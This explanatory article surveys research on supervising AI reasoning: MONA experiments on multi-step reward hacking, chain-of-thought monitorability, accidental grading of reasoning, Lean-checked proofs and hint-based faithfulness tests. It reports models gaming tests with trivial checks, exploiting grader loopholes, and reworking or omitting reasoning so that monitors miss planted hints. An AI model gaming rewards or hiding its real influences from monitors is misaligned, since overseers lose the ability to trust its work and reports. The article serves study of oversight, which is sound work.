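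For AI agents that search the web or use software, correct steps and success are less closely connected. An agent can make a pointless search and still finish its task. Fan and colleagues' method improved checkers for these agents much less, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, and made one checker worse on one of the four tests.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step checker with fixed rules. Each part of a program declares what kind of data it takes in and gives out, and software checks every step against these declarations. This requires no step labels, and there is no learned checker for a model to game. But the method catches only mistakes that violate the declarations, so a rule that requires a date will accept the wrong date.

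## Training experiments on gaming and on honest reasoning

Ought wanted feedback on individual steps mainly because it expected this to prevent gaming. But developers often reward steps within ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to maximise its total reward over a task. The model can then learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking and proposes a way to remove the incentive for it.

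### Approval in advance

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training is short-sighted because each action earns credit only for its immediate reward. An overseer provides the non-myopic approval by judging how useful the action is likely to be for the rest of the task.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model learns to choose the action at step *t* that maximises the expected value of

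*r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ,

where *A*ₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer has to decide on *A*ₜ without seeing what the action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a model trained on the second formula has an incentive to influence its current reward and approval, but none to influence later ones.

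In the coding experiment, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The reward for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's reward.

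One problem was to write a function that sorts a list. Ten identical tests on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are valid and correct, so they get full marks. A function that returns its input unchanged passes all ten, and because it is eight characters shorter than the correct function, it gets an extra 0.016. On a problem the model can't solve, easy tests can add far more, up to a full point. Even an overseer who gave such tests the lowest possible score would take away only 0.1.

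Farquhar and colleagues trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA ten times each, with the same feedback. After 300 to 400 training steps, both versions wrote better programs, but the ordinary version's tests were already narrower. By about 500 steps, it was repeating one trivial test ten times and writing wrong programs that passed. It earned more reward than the MONA version, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that weren't used in training.

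The MONA version avoided the trick without being told that easy tests were bad. The program's reward never reached the test-writing step, so easy tests brought no benefit. The feedback didn't reward varied tests either, so their variety presumably came from what the model had learned earlier. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the model was instructed to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

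MONA doesn't prevent gaming within a single step, such as writing a program that merely recognises the tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is usually easier to detect, as long as developers keep the steps small enough to judge.

### What the overseer has to foresee

The drawback of MONA is that a model won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol, it played a move that top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues think that MONA could hardly have produced such a move, and they don't recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes they considered limited in scale. They intend it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

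MONA can still produce a model that is better than its overseer. If the approval accurately measures how well an expert would do after each possible action, the trained model will do at least as well as the expert, and it may do better by choosing the best action every time.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the accuracy of the approval in a simple grid game. The model is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a point for each box, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the model can score twice by blocking the camera first. With accurate approval, MONA produced the intended behaviour. With less accurate approval, the model failed the task more often unless it could learn from rewards several steps ahead. Learning from rewards further ahead made it more capable, but when those rewards were far enough ahead, it learned to block the camera.

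Gaming can return if the overseer bases its approval on what actually happens. In another experiment, on loan applications, the overseer let a fixed copy of the model finish the task and then judged the result. Gaming returned because the model could again earn approval by setting up a later result. Consulting a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, has a similar problem, because traders may correctly predict that an action will earn a high reward without mentioning that it does so by cheating.

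Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal overseer in the grid game with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the original data, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the task 91.5% of the time by the end of training, while models trained with MONA never gamed it and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Models trained with Heath's best learned overseer also never gamed the task, but they behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained these models for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The result is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe, since a model that can barely do the task has had little chance to learn to cheat at it.

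Byrnes worried that supervisors who can't follow a project will be unable to recognise good next steps. These experiments don't resolve that worry, because their steps were easy to judge, but they do show that step feedback alone is not enough to prevent gaming. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the coding model received feedback on both of its steps and still gamed them. Keeping later rewards from influencing earlier steps prevented the gaming.

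### Why OpenAI leaves the reasoning ungraded

OpenAI's approach to its reasoning models looks like the reverse of Ought's advice, because it rewards outcomes and tries not to grade the chain of thought. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that if training rewards only the results of a model's reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad aims or ideas in that reasoning. People can then read the chain of thought to learn how the model behaves in new situations. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

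Penalising bad thoughts in a model's reasoning can remove them from the text without removing the behaviour. Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions the cheating in its reasoning on 80 of them. A monitor that catches every mention leaves 920 tasks unflagged, of which 20, or about 2%, involve cheating. Now suppose the developer penalises these mentions, and the model still cheats on 100 tasks but mentions it on only 10. Of the 990 unflagged tasks, 90, or about 9%, now involve cheating. A clean chain of thought has become much weaker evidence of honest work, even though the drop in flags from 80 to 10 looks like a great improvement.

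This seems to conflict with OpenAI's own 2023 announcement, which listed as a safety benefit that process supervision trains a model to write reasoning people endorse. Whether it does depends on how people use the reasoning. Grading the reasoning does little harm if they want an argument. A mathematician can still check whether DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs are valid, even though DeepSeek's graders shaped every one of them. But grading can destroy the evidence people need if they want to learn about the model itself, such as whether it meant to cheat.

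The two sides also mean different things by "process". In Ought's proposal, it is the work that separate components pass to each other, such as a list of relevant studies. In MONA, it is the model's actions, such as writing a set of tests. For Pachocki, it is the text a model writes for itself before it acts. A developer could therefore follow much of the advice from both sides by having an overseer approve a model's actions in advance and leaving its chain of thought ungraded.

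Ought and OpenAI would still disagree on some points. Ought wanted to limit how much hidden thinking each component does, while OpenAI lets its models think at length and relies on being able to read their reasoning. OpenAI also accepts the risk that outcome rewards will teach a model to cheat, in order to have a better chance of noticing when it does. Ought's approach is safer if people can judge the steps, and OpenAI's is more useful if they can't but the model's reasoning remains readable.

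Keeping thoughts and actions apart is also becoming harder. Pachocki writes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, so feedback can affect the reasoning as well. Pachocki gives this as one reason OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on the chain of thought.

### Ungraded reasoning can still mislead

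A model may leave something out of its reasoning even when training doesn't directly reward hiding it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that grading only the output can affect the reasoning. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking thoughts too. And because a model's output depends on the reasoning before it, safe-looking thoughts can make a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output also reinforces those thoughts.

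An accident in the loan experiment supports the same conclusion. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarise each application and then decide on the loan from its summary alone. They built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and changing the stated nationality made its decisions much worse. Yet the monitor rarely penalised a summary. In one run, the researchers reversed the penalty by mistake, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the results were much the same. They suspected that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before the experiment began.

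*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that outcome rewards sometimes also make reasoning easier to monitor, even when developers aren't aiming for this, probably because training narrows the model's reasoning to more predictable patterns. The gains were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and training with longer reasoning could reduce them even when it improved performance. Leaving reasoning ungraded avoids one known cause of misleading text, but developers still have to test whether the text is informative.

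### When companies graded reasoning by accident

OpenAI unknowingly broke its own rule in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, by giving the AI graders that helped set the rewards access to the chain of thought. It discovered this after building a system to search for such mistakes. The company investigated whether the access had made the models harder to monitor, and asked Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to comment on a draft of its report.

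In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood assessed OpenAI's two main lines of evidence. Letting the graders read the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards they gave, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. These scores come from 13 evaluations in 24 environments, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

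Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage. It said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about using the affected models. The rest was about rare effects that neither line of evidence would reveal.

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose the model's reasoning mentioned a wish for power in one in a thousand of those attempts, and the grader lowered the reward each time. That would be about 15 in every million attempts overall. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood Research estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed something of this kind.

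Even fifteen in a million can be a large number at the scale on which companies train these models. OpenAI compared graders and couldn't rule out that reading the reasoning had changed 1% of the affected grades. Redwood guessed that training involved ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). If so, the changed grades could have covered up to 1.5 billion of them. OpenAI also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one used more affected examples than any released model had. But these experiments tested properties such as how confident the reasoning sounded, and a model might learn to stop mentioning a rare bad aim much sooner than it learns to sound confident.

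Even in the bad scenario, Redwood Research expected that the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad aims. Redwood also warned against concentrating only on direct grading, because companies sometimes train new models on text from older ones, and a new model could pick up misleading habits of reasoning that way.

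Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. OpenAI added answers to Redwood Research's most important questions before publishing, but kept the amount of training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood wrote that the report would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively. So anyone who uses the models' reasoning as evidence also has to trust OpenAI's account of how it trained the models.

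Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had already exposed a smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains of thought near the end of its training. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after finding that earlier error.

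### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Developers might be able to train reasoning without specifying which thoughts the model should have. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. This reward requires neither a monitor nor examples of bad behaviour.

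The aim is to increase the *mutual information* between the reasoning and the output. This is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who has already read the question. Suppose a model might write any of eight programs, each in an honest or a cheating version, and all 16 possibilities are equally likely. Someone who has read only the question has 4 bits of uncertainty. If the reasoning reveals which program the model will write, but not which version, 1 bit remains, so the mutual information is 3 bits.

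A monitor looking for cheating would learn nothing from that reasoning. Anwar and colleagues proved that reasoning must be informative about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't sufficient. They also distinguished two ways a real monitor can fall short. It may misread what the reasoning implies about the output, or it may be unable to recognise bad behaviour even when it knows the output. The three AI jurors who accepted the mistaken analysis of null characters failed in the second way, so more informative reasoning wouldn't have helped them.

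To estimate mutual information during training, the researchers have the model attempt each question 16 times. For each attempt, they calculate

log *p*(output, given its own reasoning) − log(average of *p*(output, given each of the 16 chains of thought)).

Suppose the model gives an output a probability of 0.8 after the reasoning that led to it, and 0.1 after each of the other 15 chains of thought. The average over all 16 is about 0.14, and the difference between the natural logarithms of 0.8 and this average is about 1.7. If all 16 chains of thought make the output equally likely, the difference is 0. The researchers divide this difference by the length of the output, scale it, cap it and add it to the reward for the task.

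They tested this on small models with three tasks that made cheating easy. In the first, a model wrote Python programs and could see two of the three tests. In the second, it answered hard mathematics problems, and the automatic check accepted any negative number as well as the right answer. In the third, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, and the check covered only whether the translation was valid Lean, not whether it preserved the meaning. A monitor read the question and the reasoning, and judged whether the model was about to cheat.

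On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the model was rewarded only for the task. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. When Anwar and colleagues kept both rewards and added the reward for informative reasoning, the monitor stayed accurate. The model also stopped cheating on the Python task, never started cheating on the mathematics task, and cheated less on the Lean task.

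They also had GPT-5.4-mini score how completely the reasoning covered what a reader would need to reach the answer, from 0 to 4:

| Rewards used in training | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, monitor and informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Readability scores were close to 4 in every case, so they did not show whether the reasoning was informative. Completeness scores can also mislead. On the mathematics task, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised completeness from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate.

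The method was least effective on the Lean task, where mutual information was only weakly related to the monitor's accuracy. This is a concern because Lean translation is the task most like those for which people need to rely on reasoning. There is no easy and reliable way to check whether a translation is faithful.

A model might also game the new reward, for example by repeating its answer throughout its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues tested this by training a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on difficult science questions. When the model was told that the grader favoured reasoning that made the answer predictable, 55% of the chains of thought contained the answer at least twice, compared with 4% under ordinary instructions. A judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1%. The researchers concluded that gaming made no meaningful difference to the mutual information, although their estimate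 was 26% higher when the model was told this about the grader. With ordinary instructions, the model got 82% of the questions right, compared with 91% when trained only on the task.

This reward puts pressure on the chain of thought, which OpenAI's rule is meant to avoid, but it doesn't favour harmless reasoning over plans to cheat, because a model that plans to cheat can earn the reward by writing down the plan. The theory covers only properties of the output, such as whether a program cheats, not properties of the model, such as whether it knows it is being tested. A model could also earn the reward by settling on an answer first and then writing a detailed explanation of it, so informative reasoning may not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

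## Machine-checked proofs and trust without a view of the model

A formal proof justifies its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion by different reasoning. AI models have now proved famous conjectures in the formal language Lean, and people can be sure of the results while knowing very little about how the models work.

### How Lean checks a proof

To prove a theorem in Lean, a user writes a formal *statement* of it and then a proof. Both can draw on Mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have vetted. Every proof rests on *axioms*, which are assumptions accepted without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three standard axioms, one of which allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

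Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, illustrates it with the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Here is one way to write this:

```
def IsOdd (m : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, m = 2 * k + 1

theorem odd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k, h⟩
  exact ⟨2 * k * k + 2 * k, by rw [h]; ring⟩
```

The first line defines an odd number as one that equals 2*k* + 1 for some natural number *k*. The next line is the statement. The proof then takes an odd number *n*, with its *k*, and has to find a number that plays the same part for *n*². It offers 2*k*² + 2*k*, and the word "ring" calls a routine that does the algebra:

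*n*² = (2*k* + 1)² = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1.

For example, 7 is 2 × 3 + 1, and 49 is 2 × 24 + 1.

Lean expands these short instructions into a complete proof, in which every step follows one of a fixed set of rules. A small program called the *kernel* then checks each step. If the author had given 2*k*² + *k* by mistake, the proof would fail, because with *k* = 1 it would need 9 to equal 7.

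The kernel checks the proof in the same way whether 2*k*² + 2*k* came from careful algebra or a lucky guess. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* explains this principle for a small teaching system, where the search for a proof can take a bad route and its helper routines can contain bugs, because none of them can create a theorem without passing the final check. A language model can be one more untrusted part of the search. Unlike the graders that DeepSeek trained to score proofs in ordinary language, the kernel has no learned preferences for a model to exploit.

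### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

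On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It came with a four-page announcement but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean: does the formal statement match the theorem people have in mind, does the code compile, does it prove that statement, and is the proof valid?

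Only the first question needed human judgment, and experts had already answered it, because Mathlib contained a carefully vetted statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026) reproduces it in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In words, it is:

For every complex number *s*, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

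Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(*n* + 1) runs through −2, −4, −6 and so on, as it should. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the statement leaves out *s* = 1, where the zeta function has no proper value.

People used software to answer the other questions. Dozens of people compiled the code. The community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. This check matters because Lean lets authors define their own notation, so a dishonest author could display a familiar theorem while proving something else. Sutherland confirmed that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Several independently written kernels then checked the proof, which involved nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. One kernel took 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took just over three.

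The checkers didn't have to read Claude's chain of thought, decide whether it was faithful, or find out which ideas came from Alpöge. They also didn't need to know how many attempts had failed. If a model writes a thousand proofs and only one is valid, that one is as good as if it had been the first attempt. By contrast, when companies publish only their best test results, a perfect record may be luck.

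On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the shorter version's theorem statements are identical to the original's and that all six kernels used in the check accepted it. Neither version records how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Accepting the theorem because of these checks is process-based justification, but it relies on the steps of the argument, which may be quite different from the steps the model took.

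### What people still have to trust

The Lean Language Reference points out that Lean can't check whether a statement is the one its author intended. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. This is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If someone accidentally added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof that had nothing to do with Fermat's theorem.

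Some statements are much harder to check than the Riemann hypothesis. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, which it probably couldn't have done if they were wrong.

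A paper can also come with valid Lean code that proves something less than its main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and by Xena's count, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't said it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

The checking software can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Lean's official kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. The proof was invalid and exploited a different bug in each program, as de Moura describes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026).

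Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. But nanoda's developers had already fixed its bug, so anyone using the current version would have been protected. De Moura reports that when OpenAI then helped search Lean's kernel for more bugs, nanoda caught every one the search found.

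Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against honest mistakes, since a mistake is unlikely to trigger bugs in both. They protect less well against a model that keeps trying until both accept something. If exploiting the bugs is easier than proving the theorem, the model may find an exploit first, which would be a form of gaming. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this is still a theoretical worry, having seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless asked to. The Lean Language Reference nevertheless puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead.

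The strongest response so far is a checker that has been proved correct. Claude wrote one, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. However, the proof was itself checked by the official kernel, which could have bugs, as could the compiler that turns con-leche into machine code. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, and proved that the translation followed the same checking method.

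Both versions accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude helped write the proof and two of its checkers. People and programs that had nothing to do with Claude also checked the proof, and all of them would have had to miss any remaining error. Claude's role would be alarming if the checkers it helped write were the only ones, or if people had to take its word that they worked.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

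After the certification, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but most of them couldn't explain why. Rubinstein began writing a guide to present the proof in the style of ordinary number theory so that people could study it, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps unproved.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the same argument in fourteen parts. In outline, the proof first shows that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit across long stretches of numbers, which is the only difficult step. A zero to the right of the line would contradict that limit, so there are none. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs each zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

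This outline gives a reader some idea of why the theorem is true, but no good reason to believe it, since the hard part is missing. The kernels' verdict is an excellent reason to believe the theorem, but it doesn't show why the theorem is true. Mathematicians want to know that too, because they hope to use the new ideas on other problems. Even a complete guide would explain only the theorem, not how Claude came up with the argument.

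The argument that people read may not be the one that the computer checked. In December 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The Lean proof covers one such space, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) that the accompanying papers go further and state, for example, that there are infinitely many.

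The papers also give two different proofs that the conjecture is false. The first uses tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped to develop, but Morrison (2026) notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* that the Lean proof follows the second. Someone who studies only the first proof can be certain that the conjecture is false, because Lean has checked the second, without being certain that the first is valid. Morrison has started a project to formalise the first proof too.

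### How far the method reaches

Programs are a natural next use for machine-checked proofs, because people can state many requirements for a program exactly. For example, a formal proof that a program never writes past the memory it has reserved would have settled the question about null characters that misled three AI jurors. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, expects language models to make such proofs far more practical. When engineers verified seL4, the core of an operating system, they spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on designing and writing the code. Models can take over much of that work, and once the statement to be proved is right, it hardly matters how they write the proof.

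In another example, from de Moura's talk *Lean* (2026), an AI rewrote the compression program zlib in Lean and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and data smaller than about a gigabyte. It would be true even of a program that left all data unchanged, so it doesn't guarantee that files get smaller. The AI's version also passed zlib's test suite, which is evidence about some of what the theorem leaves out. The justification for trusting the program is therefore process-based for one property and outcome-based for others.

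Medical diagnosis is much harder to specify. Suppose a model proves in Lean that a patient has pneumonia, from the premises that the patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on an X-ray, and that everyone with these three signs has pneumonia. The proof is valid, but the last premise is false, and Lean can't check that premise or the X-ray. If a doctor is 80% sure that all the premises of such a proof are true, the proof supports at least 80% confidence in the diagnosis, but any further confidence has to come from elsewhere.

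Forecasts have the same problem. Lean can confirm that if a vaccine reduces infections by 5% a year, they will have fallen by almost 79% after thirty years, but it can't confirm that the 5% yearly reduction will continue. Policy conclusions are hard even to state formally. A model could prove that a tax would raise a certain amount under a given set of economic equations, but nobody has a formal definition of a wise tax. Formal proof can still help by removing mistakes in the deductions, so that people can concentrate on the premises. It is least useful when most of the doubt is about the premises, as it usually is with the long-range questions that concerned Ought.

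Unless a theorem is about the model itself, its proof reveals almost nothing about the model's goals. A deceptive model could write a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and every kernel would accept it. The proof also doesn't make the model's next answer reliable. If the model took a thousand attempts to find one valid proof, the theorem is certain, but a similar unchecked answer from the same model is probably wrong.

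## Tests of whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A formal proof is valid however a model found it, but a diagnosis or forecast comes with no such proof. People who read the chain of thought behind a diagnosis or forecast often take it as a record of how the model reached its conclusion. For *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods. In 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, a method or safety argument depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's real computation.

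To test whether the written reasoning produced the answer, researchers change the question or the reasoning and see how this affects the answer. Reading the reasoning isn't enough, because an invented account can be as fluent as a true one.

### Planting a hint

The most common test gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether it admits to using it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed these steps:

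1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to D.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If the reasoning argues for D from chemistry and never mentions the professor, it has probably left out something that changed the answer.

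Turpin and colleagues used an early version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave the models a prompt with worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the models never mentioned the pattern in their explanations and wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

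Neither model had the training that teaches newer models to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two models that had this training. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. Young adds that when Chen and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning and it learned to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

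Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended little on model size but heavily on the type of hint. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints that supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but 53.9% of those attributed to a professor. When the hint was that the model had given this answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was 35.5%. A monitor may therefore do well at detecting obvious rule-breaking while missing the influence of ordinary social pressure.

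DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they also depend on the grading method. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young graded the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A keyword search gave 74.4%, and a keyword search followed by a panel of AI judges gave 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which counted a hint as acknowledged only if the reasoning depended on it, gave 69.7%.

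Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their answers only 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in its reasoning 93% of the time and never in an answer.

Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, ran a hint test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each model, they chose 60 hard science questions that it had answered correctly in at least two of four attempts, then planted a wrong answer in a tag that looked like data about the question. Every model chose the planted answer more often with the hint than without it. They measured concealment as the rate at which a model chose the planted answer without acknowledging the tag, minus the rate at which it chose that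 answer when there was no tag. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. The figures for closed models may overstate concealment, because outsiders often see only summaries of those models' reasoning.

Gemini 3 Flash followed the simple hint most often but hid it at only an average rate, while GPT-5.5 followed it moderately often and hid it most. Dhoot and colleagues also tested the open model OLMo-3 at several stages of its training. After training on examples of good reasoning, it often worked out the right answer, noticed the conflict with the tag, and openly switched to the tag's answer. After further training on which of two responses people prefer, it followed the tag less often. But when it did, it was more likely to rework its argument until it reached the planted answer and present this as its own insight.

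### What silence about a hint means

A hint test can show that the written reasoning left out a cause of the answer, but not that the rest of it is false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that any account in words must omit much of a model's computation, so reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than untrue. They had small models attempt each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would mention the hint. For Google's gemma-3-4b, given a hint from a professor and 16 attempts, the chance was close to 90%. They take this as evidence that the hint was often part of the model's reasoning but missing from the text.

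This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a user normally reads only one attempt. A model that mentions the hint in 13% of its attempts will mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). More attempts also made little difference when the hint was a tag or a visual mark. Still, Zaman and Srivastava are right that "unfaithful" covers two different faults. Someone who wants to know every influence on a loan decision needs complete reasoning, while someone checking whether the model did a particular calculation doesn't need the text to mention the other influences.

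Acknowledging a hint doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful, either. A model's written reasoning might mention the professor's opinion and then give five other reasons that had no effect on the answer.

### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers can also edit the reasoning while keeping the question the same. Suppose a model is working out the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is 13 cm, and would go on to answer 30 cm. A researcher changes the 13 to 16 and lets the model continue. If it answers 33 cm, it used the number in the text. If it answers 30 cm without pointing out a mistake, it got the right length from somewhere else. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model's unedited reasoning contains a wrong intermediate result, but the model later uses the right one without noting a correction.

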